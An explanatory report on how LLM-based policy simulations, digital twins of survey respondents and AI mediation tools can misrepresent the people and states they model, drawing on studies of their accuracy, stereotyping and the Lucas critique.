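# How AI policy simulations and AI mediators can misrepresent the people and states they model

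## What are these tools, and who uses them?

Before adopting a policy, governments run computer models to predict how people will respond, and mediators have begun to use AI to help the parties to a dispute reach agreement. In Singapore, public officers can use a tool called Echo to test a government message on AI personas before citizens see it. *Before It Goes Public*, published in September 2026 by GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, describes Echo and gives the example of a British poster from January 2021 that urged people to stay home and save lives. The poster showed women home-schooling, cleaning and minding children while the only man relaxed on a sofa, and the public took it as a message about gender roles. Echo's personas are meant to raise such complaints before a message goes out.

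In the same month as the poster, Stephanie Williams, then the UN's acting envoy for Libya, used an AI-powered chat to ask 1,000 Libyans about their country's peace process. *ASRSG Williams conducts digital dialogue with 1000 Libyans* (2021), an announcement by UNSMIL, the UN mission in Libya, reports that 76% of them favoured holding national elections that December. Williams promised to use the answers in the talks her mission was running between Libyan factions.

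A policy simulation is a computer model for estimating what a policy would do, or how people would respond to it, before anyone adopts it. An AI mediator is an AI system that helps parties reach agreement by summarising views, proposing terms or drafting text, either alone or in support of a human mediator. Echo and the Libyan chat are modest examples, because Echo tests an announcement more than a policy, and Williams did the mediating in Libya. But in both cases, an official learned what people think from software output that could have been wrong.

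### Three ways to simulate a policy

To tell a government what a new fuel tax would do, an economist might start from an equation. If drivers cut their fuel use by 3% for every 10% rise in price, a tax that raises the price by 20% would cut fuel use by about 6%. Equation-based models link many such relations, and the large economic ones usually assume that markets settle into equilibrium, with supply equal to demand. Qu's *No Humans Were Harmed in the Making of This Paper*, a student prize essay from MIT, recounts critics' long-standing complaint that this assumption makes the models a poor guide to crises and other big changes.

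An agent-based model simulates many simple actors that follow rules, instead of using an overall equation. Here it might contain 10,000 drivers, each with an income, a commute and a rule such as "take the bus once fuel costs more than a tenth of your pay". Over a simulated year, the buses may fill up and some drivers may return to their cars, though nobody wrote an equation for that. The usual objection is that the results depend on the rules the researcher wrote. If real people would respond to the tax by moving house but the model has no rule for that, the results will leave it out. This kind of fault is called misspecification, a mismatch between a model's structure or assumptions and the process it is meant to describe.

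The newest kind replaces the rule with a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that produces text in reply to instructions. A simulated person is an LLM instructed to answer or act as a described individual or member of a group. The researcher still writes the descriptions and words the questions, and the rest of the behaviour comes from training data that the researcher didn't choose and, as Qu concedes, usually can't inspect. Qu nevertheless thinks that using an LLM answers the objection to agent-based models, because the researcher no longer programs the behaviour, but that seems too generous.

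Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) gives an unusually full account of how to build an LLM simulation. Pew, an American polling organisation, wanted to compare simulated answers with real ones, and went about it roughly like this:

1. Choose a population. Pew started from three surveys of its standing panel of randomly selected US adults, and used 6,700 people from January 2026, 3,398 from March and 4,981 from April.
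2. Write the descriptions. Each real respondent got a "digital twin", a simulated person with that respondent's characteristics.
3. Put the questions to each simulated person separately. Two twins with nearly the same profile are free to give different answers, as two real people might.
4. Add up the answers. Pollsters give each respondent a weight, so that groups who rarely answer surveys count in proportion to their numbers, and Pew could do the same with the twins. If w is a respondent's weight and y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the estimated share of "yes" is the sum of w × y over all respondents, divided by the sum of w.

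Since every twin has a full set of answers, Pew could also break the results down by age, race or party and see which groups the model got wrong.

To test a policy, a government would give simulated people the proposal in place of a survey question. Harvard's Ash Center describes how a campaign strategist could ask simulated voters whether they would back position A or position B, then try variants of A, then ask men and women separately. Simulated people always respond, so the questions can continue indefinitely.

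Pew could compare the simulated answers with real ones. Checking a model's output against evidence from the people or events it models is called validation. Smith (2026) reports in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that validation showed the simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups. Most users of these tools, such as a ministry asking about a tax that nobody has paid yet, will have no real answers to check against.

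### What AI does in a mediation

Wählisch and Kufus (2025), in *Leveraging AI in peace processes*, use "peace mediation" for facilitated dialogue and negotiation between the parties to a conflict. Both have worked on such processes, for the UN and for the Finnish peace foundation CMI. In and around a mediation, AI can do several quite different jobs:

- Summarising what people think. In 2020 the UN's Yemen envoy used Remesh, a commercial platform on which hundreds of civil society representatives gave their views anonymously. Software of this type clusters similar views, and can let participants vote on each other's answers.
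- Translating. The US State Department uses AI to translate documents and summarise information, according to a Bloomberg column carried by Investor.bg.
- Simulating a party. The Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has built "Xibot", which imitates Xi Jinping. UNIAN's *Моделі ШІ можуть допомогти Україні та РФ укласти мирну угоду*, a Ukrainian summary of reporting by *The Economist*, describes it as one of several such bots.
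- Proposing terms. The same lab made a simulator for a Ukraine settlement that draws on expert data, media analysis and an archive of 374 peace agreements. A user enters priorities, and the simulator generates a draft deal and rates how acceptable its provisions would be to the main parties.
- Drafting text for the parties to sign, or a group statement, meaning a text written to express what a group of people can jointly endorse. The Habermas Machine, a research system from Google DeepMind, drafts group statements.

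All of these tools can assist a human mediator, who decides what to do with the output. An AI that replaced the mediator would have to decide whom to ask, what to pass on and when to present an offer. Something like this has existed for years for small disputes. At a session hosted by Harvard's Belfer Center, the mediator Jeffrey Seul recalled eBay's early use of simple algorithms to settle disputes between buyers and sellers.

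But a tool that assists a mediator can also take over some of the mediator's decisions. Hirblinger (2022), in *When Mediators Need Machines (and Vice Versa)*, describes mediators as information brokers who build trust by giving the parties information that reduces their uncertainty. He argues that mediators can't keep this role without machines, because conflicts now generate more data than any team can read, and that the machines can't be carried over from one conflict to the next without people. A mediator who has time to read only a machine's summary, for example, is no longer choosing what to leave out of it.

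### What a party says, what it needs and what it would settle for

A tenant and a landlord are arguing about next year's rent. The tenant writes that she'll pay £900 a month, and the landlord writes that he wants £1,100. These are their positions, meaning what each party says it wants. An interest is what a party needs or values that leads it to take a position. The tenant wants to stay near her daughter's school, and the landlord can't afford to have the flat stand empty. Each also has a reservation value, the worst terms they would accept rather than walk away. She would pay up to £1,050 before a flat further away became the better deal, and he would accept as little as £980 to avoid looking for a new tenant. Both would therefore prefer any rent between £980 and £1,050 to walking away, but neither has put their limit in writing. A two-year lease might be worth more to both of them than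 the £70 they are actually bargaining over.

From here on, misrepresentation means a model's account of a party's interests that is inaccurate, wrongly weighted or given without the party's authority. Suppose the tenant and the landlord bring in an AI mediator. It might tell the landlord that his tenant cares only about price, which is inaccurate. Or it might correctly list the rent and the school as her concerns but weight them equally, when she would give up almost anything else to keep the school.

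The weighting problem occurs on a larger scale in policy simulations, because they often add up gains and losses across a whole population. A social welfare function is the formula a model uses to combine gains and losses to different people into one score. Counting a pound lost by a poor household the same as a pound lost by a rich one is a choice about weights, even if nobody discussed it.

An account can be accurate and still misrepresent someone. Suppose the mediator tells the landlord that his tenant would pay up to £1,050. This is true, and the weighting is fine, but she never agreed to let the mediator say it, and it could cost her £70 a month.

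In March 2026, the news outlet Axios published a figure for how many Americans trust their doctors and nurses. *It's kind of like magic* (Key, 2026) recounts that the figure came from Aaru, a start-up that questions AI-generated personas, and that the article didn't at first label it as simulated. The figure may well have been about right, but nobody had asked the people whose trust it was supposed to measure, as Pereira and Xing also point out in *AI use needs a cautionary pause when it comes to public opinion*.

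Designers have to decide how far a tool should go beyond what people say. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) borrows two terms for this choice from the theory of political representation. An AI delegate mirrors the preferences a person expresses, while an AI trustee judges what would serve that person best. A trustee is more useful when its judgement is right, but it can be wrong in many more ways. A delegate for the tenant would repeat "£900". A trustee might propose the two-year lease, which could be exactly what she needs, or a serious mistake if she is secretly planning to move.

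### Evidence, or part of the decision

In *AI preference prediction and policy making*, the ethicists Lim and Savulescu (2026) distinguish two ways governments can use predictions of what people want. A prediction can be evidence that informs the people who decide, or it can be part of the decision procedure itself. For example, a council might be considering closing a street to cars. If a simulation suggests that shopkeepers will object to losing deliveries, and an official goes and asks them, the council is using the prediction as evidence. The prediction becomes part of the procedure if the council counts the simulated residents' answers as votes and closes the street because 51% are in favor.

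Lim and Savulescu argue for the first kind of use. They point out that representatives often get their constituents' preferences wrong, and that consulting the public directly can be expensive. Predictions could help policymakers screen a proposal for objections, check their own beliefs about what the public would accept, and justify what they propose. Lim and Savulescu consider the worries about AI in policymaking legitimate, but think this use can avoid or reduce them.

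Screening seems the easiest of these uses to defend. A false alarm takes up an official's afternoon with phone calls, and an ordinary consultation can still bring out a real objection that the model missed, provided the council still holds one. Justification is harder to defend. A minister who tells parliament that a model predicts 60% support is using the prediction to win the argument, and it then partly takes the place of a vote that was never held. Much depends on whether somebody asks real people afterwards, but the tools are appealing because they save the money and time this takes.

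### Who uses them as of late 2026

Companies already sell simulations of people. Aaru says clients use its technology "to select candidates for office", and the British firm Prime Radiant told Key that it was building tools for a mayoral election that would suggest topics to canvassers street by street. Both companies are describing their own products, so their claims may be overstated. Echo is an example from government, and eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) mentions systems that model how "rural voters" might react to climate legislation.

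The Libyan dialogues remain among the clearest cases of AI used in a live peace negotiation. In October 2020, two days before a series of meetings with young Libyans began, UNSMIL held a two-hour online dialogue with about 1,000 people aged 18 to 30. Most wanted elections as soon as possible, and when the mission asked what would happen if all current efforts failed, the most common answer was "war". In the January 2021 dialogue, over 70% of participants welcomed the results of a recent committee meeting in Geneva, and 69% wanted a unified interim government before the elections.

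These were real people giving their own answers, which avoids the main risk of simulated ones. According to the Bloomberg column, the platform ran on ordinary mobile phones and handled local dialects, so it could include more voices than a traditional consultation. Still, the percentages describe only the people who logged in, not those who had no connection or were afraid to use one. Wählisch and Kufus report that CMI has since run digital dialogues in Sudan in 2023 and in Yemen in 2024–25.

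Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, put together his own AI assistant, which he describes in *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Speech at AI Engineer Singapore* (Balakrishnan, 2026). It runs on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, and he talks to it over WhatsApp. It stores speeches and transcripts he has chosen, many of them his own, and helps him draft briefs, speeches and answers to parliamentary questions. He says he hasn't dared to switch it off. He limits it to material that is already public or that he would not mind losing to a hacker, and he told his audience that "you cannot delegate accountability". He uses the assistant daily, but he is its only user, and it does not simulate the public or act as a mediator.

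Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian envoy in the talks with Washington over Ukraine, described a more partisan use of AI at a Russian AI conference in 2026. He said one can ask an AI what an agreement might look like, and then ask how to make it reflect the Russian position more. According to the headline of UNN's *Putin's representative said he is discussing the details of a peace agreement* (2026), he is doing this for the Ukraine deal itself. Gândul's *Emisarul de pace al lui Putin, Kirill Dmitriev, mizează pe inteligența artificială*, which relies on the Russian agency TASS, reports more carefully that he was talking about diplomacy in general and didn't say whether he had used AI in those talks. Either way, using AI to improve one side's draft is advocacy rather than mediation.

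MOVE 37, a Belfer Center project, is at the research stage. Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) describes a February session where the team presented plans for dashboards that track each country's position, "sandboxes" for trying out strategies, and live transcription and translation. One speaker, Gabriela Ramos, had helped negotiate UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which involved 193 countries and 55,000 comments, and said she could have used such help. Charlie Posniak, a researcher on the project, listed problems his team has yet to solve. Negotiations change as the parties react to each other, parties deliberately misstate what they want, and it isn't clear what would count as success when many parties want different things.

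At the same session Robyn Scott, who runs a training company for public servants, cited a survey of 5,000 of them. Over 90% saw great promise in AI for the public sector, but only 26% said they understood their country's ethical framework for it, and many pilots had no systematic evaluation.

The broadest account of mediators' views comes from a workshop that CSIS held with the Doha Forum, a diplomatic conference in Qatar, for more than 45 mediators and technology experts. In *AI and the Future of Mediation*, Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds report that the mediators felt the most pressure from the number and complexity of the actors in a conflict and from fragmented information. Their main worries about AI were trust, confidentiality and misrepresentation. The report says AI should support work that the mediator controls before, during and after the talks, while people make the political judgements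 and build trust. It recommends starting with a narrow pilot of a scenario simulation tool. It also recommends mediation-specific tests of AI, training and operating rules for mediators, and partnerships to adopt the tools securely.

This is a record of informed opinion, and a group that included many mediators could be expected to conclude that mediators should stay in charge. It doesn't measure how well AI does any of the work. But the recommendation to begin with a narrow pilot suggests that the practice is at an early stage. Benjamin Jensen, who directs the CSIS lab, also says in WBHM's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* that it is still in its infancy.

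There is no publicly known case of an AI mediating alone between states. Conciliation Resources, a peacebuilding charity, describes chatbots that mediate by themselves as imaginable in the not-so-distant future. *Can AI broker peace?* (2026), a Bloomberg column reprinted in The Star, says that no serious diplomat would bet on an AI to negotiate an end to the war in Ukraine. Diplomacy is secretive, so private experiments may well have gone further. An AI may also already have written some of what human mediators read before talks, which is even harder for outsiders to see.

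## How faithfully do simulated people report real people's views?

The best results for simulated people come from a Stanford-led team. Its AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, following a script that ran from their life stories to their views on current issues and adding its own follow-up questions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a standard survey of American attitudes, and a personality questionnaire. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments taken from published studies. To simulate a participant, the team put the whole interview transcript into an LLM's instructions, told the model to imitate that person, and asked it the same questions.

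According to Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), a policy brief on the project, the simulated people replicated participants' GSS answers 85% as accurately as the participants replicated their own answers two weeks later. It's easy to misread this as 85% of the answers being right. People change their answers even over two weeks, so the team gave everyone the survey twice and divided one match rate by the other:

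normalised accuracy = (share of a person's answers that the simulation matches) ÷ (share of the answers that the person repeats two weeks later)

If a woman repeats 80% of her answers when asked again and her simulation matches 68% of all her original answers, the simulation scores 68 ÷ 80 = 0.85, even though it got 32% of her answers wrong.

Dividing a model's accuracy by people's own consistency is reasonable, because no model can predict answers that people give more or less at random. But the resulting score can exceed 1. Suppose someone answers at random, picking "agree" 90% of the time and "disagree" otherwise. Her answers on two occasions will match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A model that always picks "agree" will match her answers 90% of the time and score 1.10 (0.90 / 0.82).

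The bottom of the scale is more misleading than the top. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, the paper behind the brief, compare several kinds of simulation, and in a 2026 revision they reran them on Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model. Participants repeated 79.5% of their GSS answers, which gives these scores:

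| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched | Divided by 79.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Demographic description | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |

Always giving the most common answer scores 0.75 without any AI or knowledge of the individual. The interview closes half the gap between that score and people's own consistency, and the interview and survey answers together close two-thirds. That is still a real achievement, whereas a demographic description closes almost none of the gap.

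Some of the gain comes from the model finding answers in the interviews, which state the answer to about one in ten of the GSS questions and give a basis for inferring it for about four in ten more. A participant who mentions being a full-time student, for example, probably has no supervisor at work. The team had already removed survey questions that duplicated interview questions, so this overlap doesn't make the test unfair, but it does suggest that an interview helps most with questions close to what the person talked about. In the economic games, where people chose how much real money to share or risk, interviews didn't help, and no simulation predicted individual choices better than guessing the average choice would have.

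Three of the authors have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, and a fourth holds equity in it. They collected the data and did the first analyses before the company existed, but the revision came afterwards.

### Digital twins on unfamiliar questions

The largest test of simulated individuals had a much less encouraging result. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) used a panel of Americans who had each answered over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. They gave each person's answers to GPT-4.1 to make a digital twin. They then asked the real people and their twins the same new questions in 19 studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as hiring algorithms and the sharing of misinformation.

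Accuracy was scored as 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the human's, as a share of the answer scale. For example, a twin that answers 6 when its human answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748. Random answers scored 0.629, the model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and the model with only a demographic description scored 0.746. The 500 answers therefore improved accuracy by 0.002 over age, income, party and a few similar facts, a difference that was not statistically significant.

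The twins did better at telling people apart. Across people, the correlation between the twins' answers and their humans' answers averaged 0.20, compared with 0.145 for simulations based on demographic descriptions. Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can improve when accuracy doesn't. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A demographic simulation might give both a 3, while the full twins might give 3 and 5. Both methods miss each answer by one point, but only the twins put the two people in the right order. Still, 0.20 is a low correlation, which Peng and colleagues compare to the one between height and intelligence.

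Most policy users care more about averages than individuals, and the twins' averages were off by about 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is roughly the error you'd expect from asking ten real people.

Rich information helped a lot at Stanford and little here, which seems best explained by how closely the information given to the model relates to what it has to predict. The Stanford simulations used life stories and survey answers to predict other survey answers, while the Columbia twins used personality tests to predict opinions about hiring software. The Stanford economic games also fit this explanation, since there the model had to use what people say about themselves to predict what they do with money. Newer models may also be part of the explanation, but Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro too, and their best correlation, 0.232, still came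 from GPT-4.1.

In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns found a similar pattern in opinion polling. A digital twin system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Donald Trump's approval rating and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress. On newer or less prominent questions it missed by as much as 12.8 points, and newer or larger models didn't fix this. Their employer, Verasight, sells surveys of real people, so it has a stake in the answer. If they are right, this is a serious problem for policy simulation, because the proposals worth simulating are often ones that pollsters haven't asked about yet.

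### When the description is only demographic

Few governments will have a two-hour interview with each of the citizens they want to simulate. A cheaper method, which researchers call silicon sampling, is to describe each person to the model only by traits such as age, race and party. This can work only if changing the description changes the model's answers in the same way that real people's answers differ.

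Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, tested how well Mistral-7B, a small open model, predicts the survey answers of 169 groups, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29, using Pew data. The model's predicted spread of answers missed the real one by an average distance of about 0.37. Replacing another group's identity in the prompt with the correct one brought the prediction only about 0.004 closer to the group's real answers, less than 2% of the error. On one question, young adults and people aged 50 to 64 differed by 11 points, but swapping one group for the other in the prompt moved the model's answer by only 1.7 points. A version of the model tuned to follow instructions did slightly better, with the correct identity reducing its error by 3.9%.

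Robbani found some of the missing information in the model's internal activations, but little of it affected the answers. In some places, groups with similar opinions were represented close together, with correlations of up to 0.63 with the real pattern. The internal representation was least accurate for combinations of race and religion. This result comes from one independent researcher's study of one small model, and later results show that larger models use group information better. But a user who sees only the answers can't tell whether the description "Asian Hindu woman, 45" affected them.

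Suppose a minority makes up 10% of a population, and 80% of the minority and 25% of everyone else oppose a policy. Overall opposition is then 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 25% = 30.5%. A simulation that gives the minority the majority's views would put opposition at 25%, underestimating it by 5.5 percentage points overall and by 55 points among the minority.

The overall error is the minority's share of the population multiplied by the size of its disagreement, so it is smaller for smaller groups. If the minority were 3% of the population, the same mistake would shift the total by under 2 points, which is within the margin of error of an ordinary poll of 1,000 people. Errors can also cancel. If the simulation puts opposition at 25% in the 10% minority and at 31% among everyone else, the total is 30.4%, which is almost exactly right even though the minority's figure is wrong by 55 points. An accurate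 total is therefore very weak evidence that a simulation has represented a small group correctly.

### Every simulated person gives the likeliest answer

Even a model with perfect information about both groups' views could get this example wrong. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, point out that silicon sampling treats each answer as a random draw. If 70% of people like a simulated person would say yes, the simulated person should say yes in about 70% of runs. When they told GPT-4o to pick option A with probability 70% and option B with probability 30%, it picked A in all 200 runs. When they asked it for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of runs.

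Survey questions produced the same behaviour. Jang and colleagues asked 100 simulated people 100 questions from Pew surveys. On a subset, they repeated each question 50 times for the same simulated person, and in 57% of cases the answer never changed. The simulated population's error, measured as total variation distance, was 0.46, meaning that 46% of its answers would have to move to a different option to match the real survey. Giving the simulated people the descriptions of Pew's actual respondents made no significant difference.

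Then they dropped the simulated people and asked GPT-4o once per question how the public's answers would divide, which cut the error to 0.22. This method also worked better on the 25 questions that the model described worst. GPT-4o had information about public opinion that it failed to reproduce when it had to act as one person at a time.

This failure has a very different effect on the minority example from the first one. If the descriptions mention only whether someone belongs to the minority, and each simulated person gives the most likely answer for their group, then the whole minority opposes the policy and everyone else supports it. Reported opposition falls from 30.5% to 10%, and the gap between the groups grows from 55 points to 100.

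This may explain why some researchers find simulated groups too similar while Pew, as Smith reported, found the differences between groups exaggerated. A model that ignores the description makes the groups alike, while one that follows it but always gives the most likely answer exaggerates their differences. In both cases, simulated people within a group agree with each other too much. The second simulation leaves out the quarter of the majority who oppose the policy and the fifth of the minority who support it.

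Jang and colleagues trace much of the problem to instruction tuning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. In OLMo-2, a model whose developers released every stage of its training, the error on simple sampling tasks rose from 0.24 before this stage to 0.44 after it. They suspect that rewarding a model for its single best answer teaches it to repeat that answer. Shuffling the answer options and rewording the question for each simulated person reduced the survey error from 0.46 to 0.36 at no extra cost, and it brought the gaps between Democrats and Republicans closer to the real ones. Asking the model directly for the distribution of answers still worked much better, so simulating individuals looks like the wrong method for a government that only wants an overall percentage.

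### Stereotypes and invented detail

Fuller descriptions of simulated people can make a simulation less accurate when a model writes them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, simulated American presidential elections with 1,000 people per state. The simplest descriptions gave only census facts such as age, sex, race and state. In richer versions an LLM added a job and income, then hobbies and political views, and in the fullest it wrote a free-form portrait. The more the LLM added, the further left the simulated electorate moved, until every state voted Democratic in 2024. Simulations of 2016 and 2020 also drifted left, though the models had probably seen those results in training. All six open models tested showed the drift to some extent. The census facts alone came closest to the actual result, though a reader might well find the full portraits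 the most convincing.

In other cases the extra detail doesn't reliably help. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, compared two small open models with the European Social Survey, using 685 people from each of 30 countries and 42 questions. When given only age, birth year and gender, the models couldn't reproduce how countries differ, and the typical correlation between simulated and real national averages was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52. Adding education, income, politics and more brought no consistent improvement, and predictions for individuals were nearly worthless in every version. Averaging the survey results of neighbouring countries, which needs no LLM, gave more accurate national figures than any version of the simulation.

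Wang also found that small changes to the prompt could reverse the result. When the answer scale had only numbers, the models ranked countries backwards on some questions, apparently because they treated a high number as agreement when it meant disagreement. Labelling both ends of the scale in words fixed this.

Replacing individual variety with a single national or group expectation is close to what people usually mean by stereotyping. The Columbia twins did this too. Their answers were about twice as close to those of a simulation given only the person's demographics as to the person's own. Peng and colleagues found less variation among twins than among humans on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Earlier work that Wang reviews suggests that a model told to take on an identity may also reproduce how outsiders portray the group instead of how its members answer. Rich self-reports seem to reduce stereotyping.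 The Stanford simulations built from interviews and surveys agreed with the actual person 3.6 percentage points more often than with the demographic prediction.

Models may also rate social groups differently from the people they stand in for. In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, a study of stereotypes from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues asked 193 people and five open models to rate 50 groups, such as Black transgender women. The models rated historically marginalised groups more negatively than people did and privileged groups more positively. The distance between model and human ratings was 1.5 to 2 times the baseline variation within the human ratings. In all five models, that distance also differed by more than the researchers' fairness threshold between groups defined by disability, race, nationality, language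 and social class. The models stood in for people judging these groups, so the study doesn't directly measure how well models would represent the groups' own members. The results would still matter to a ministry that used simulated citizens to estimate public support for, say, a disability benefit.

Errors also vary by topic. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared simulated respondents with their real counterparts in the World Values Survey and found that their answer patterns overlapped only about 40% of the time. The bias in average answers was about twice as large for immigration questions as for moral ones.

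### Training on survey data

Most of the models above had no special training for this work, but such training helps. Park and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) an open model with 27 billion parameters on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions. It then matched 75.2% of the GSS answers of people who weren't in its training data, compared with 69.0% before fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned it with only demographic descriptions, it matched 62.2%, so the training didn't make up for having little information about the person.

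Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, trained an open model on more than 12 million published group results from about 40 European countries, without using interviews. The model starts from a real national figure and predicts how a given group will differ from it. On types of survey it had trained on, it got the direction right 84% of the time when a group really did differ from the national figure. A simple statistical model that applied each group's typical difference got 77%. Two leading general-purpose models, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, were about as good as Imam's. These larger models clearly respond to group descriptions, so any conclusion drawn from Robbani's small model should be more cautious.

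On 278 questions that Imam had kept out of the training, his model's error was 12% lower than the statistical model's. The gain is small in absolute terms: out of every 100 answers, Imam's model misplaced about 4.5 and the statistical model about 5.1, while repeating the national figure for every group would have misplaced about 5.6. These errors are much lower than the 22 and 46 in Jang's experiment, mainly because Imam's model already had the real national result. Its advantage disappeared outside familiar surveys. The general-purpose models were more accurate on a set of new questions, and an earlier version of Imam's model did worse than its starting figure on a transit operator's survey. Imam founded the company that sells the system, and nobody else can reproduce the results exactly because he hasn't released the model or the training data.

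This kind of tool still needs a survey, but it could help fill gaps in one. A statistics office with a good national poll but too few respondents in some region could use it to estimate which way that region leans. This seems to me the most promising use.

### Which uses this permits

Simulated people are good enough to help decide what to ask real people. An official can use them to test a question's wording or look for objections to a draft, as with Singapore's Echo. Park and colleagues recommend them for exploring questions and study designs before collecting human data, but say their findings don't establish that simulated answers can or should replace human ones. Wang would allow exploratory rankings of countries, but only if the user first checks each question against real answers. On a subject that has been polled often, asking a model directly how opinion is divided may give a usable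 rough figure.

The evidence doesn't support counting simulated answers as votes, or publishing them as the views of a particular group without checking them against that group. Jang and colleagues advise against using simulated populations in place of real survey data wherever policy is at stake. Courtney Kennedy, Pew's head of methods, said in a Q&A that Pew doesn't use AI to simulate public opinion, according to *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026). All of this concerns what people say today, which is easier to check than what they would do under a new policy.

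The errors are largest for people who differ from the model's default picture of their group or country. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views. Robbani's tests produced the weakest results for groups defined by race and religion together. Interviews and surveys can narrow these gaps. In the Stanford study, they cut the difference in accuracy between education groups from 6.9 points to 2.7. But researchers first have to recruit people from these groups. Americans without a high school degree should have made up 10.6% of the Stanford sample but made up only 2.3%.

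## Why can a simulation match today's opinions and still get a policy's effects wrong?

Suppose 1,000 people each earn slightly over 1,000 a month, and a government plans to pay a benefit of 200 a month to anyone who earns less than 1,000. A simulation might match these people's current opinions and working hours perfectly. If it assumes their hours won't change, it will forecast no claims from them, because they all earn too much to qualify. But someone who earns 1,010 could work a little less, earn 990, and end up with 1,190 including the benefit. If 40% of the group do this, 400 people will claim the benefit, at an unplanned cost of 80,000 a month.

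The model also classified the whole group as unaffected, although the benefit offers each member more money for less work. A ministry that relied on the model would misjudge both its budget and the group's interests, and would see no reason to consult them.

This is misspecification. The model gets cause and effect wrong by treating working hours as a fixed fact about a person, like age, when they partly depend on what work pays. Both assumptions fit the data equally well under the old rules, so even a perfect survey of current hours wouldn't show which is right. The ministry needs to know how people would respond to a cut-off, but nobody in its data has faced one.

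### Lucas's argument

The economist Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, described the general problem. Economists at the time compared policies using large equation-based models, which had roughly this form:

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here y describes the economy, x is policy and other outside influences, ε is random shocks, and θ is a set of numbers estimated from past data, such as how much households spend out of extra income. To simulate a new policy, an economist changed x and kept θ the same. Lucas objected that θ summarises people's decisions, which depend partly on what they expect the government to do, so changing the policy can change θ. Better data wouldn't solve this, because even a θ that is exactly right for the old policy can be wrong for the new one.

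One of his examples was a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. The standard estimates assumed that firms would expect the credit to last. But governments often want such a credit to be temporary, so that firms bring their investment forward, and a firm that expects it to end has an extra reason to buy now. Lucas compared the two cases with this ratio:

[1 + r + q(1 − d)] ÷ (r + d)

Lucas set the cost of capital r at 0.14 and yearly depreciation d at 0.15, and considered a credit that lasts one year and then has a one-in-five chance (q = 0.2) of returning in any given year. The ratio is then 1.31 ÷ 0.29, or about 4.5, so the credit would raise the amount of equipment firms want by about 4.5 times the standard estimate. He assumed that firms adjust fully within a year, and thought more realistic delays would lower the figure somewhat.

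Lucas's best-known example is inflation. Models at the time implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. In his account, sellers produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because each mistakes part of the general rise for higher demand for their own product. The extra output is a constant k times the gap between actual and expected inflation. If people expect 2% and get 5%, output rises by 3k. If the government keeps inflation at 5%, people come to expect it, the gap closes and the extra output disappears.

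Lucas accepted that these models forecast well, but thought their accuracy was no evidence of their value for comparing policies. Forecasters could keep re-estimating their equations and correcting for recent errors, which is impossible with a policy that hasn't started. Similarly, if simulated people match today's survey, that is some reason to trust their predictions of next month's survey under the same rules, but very little reason to trust their predictions of what people would do under different rules.

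The argument is weaker when the policy change is small. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) defends using past responses to forecast the effects of modest changes over short periods, since people may take a long time to notice that policy has shifted. Raising an existing benefit from 200 to 205 might qualify as a modest change, but introducing a payment worth a fifth of someone's wages would not.

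### Can simulated people adapt?

An LLM can at least take a new rule into account, unlike a fixed parameter θ. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), by John Horton and co-authors, argues that simulated people are less susceptible to Lucas's critique because they can reason about changed conditions. *On the limits of agency in agent-based models* (2024) makes a similar case with an epidemic simulation calibrated to the Delta wave of Covid-19, in which simulated people became less willing to isolate as they tired of restrictions.

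In *LLM Economist* (2025), simulated workers respond to taxes set by a simulated planner. The system reproduced the trade-off between equality and efficiency that economic theory predicts, and came close to the theory's recommended tax rates. A simulation like this could in principle show that people would cut their hours to get a benefit. But its tests covered only 100 simulated people and US tax brackets. Matching theory is also weaker evidence than matching how real workers behave, because LLMs, as Horton and his co-authors acknowledge, learn from economics papers as well as from accounts of what people do.

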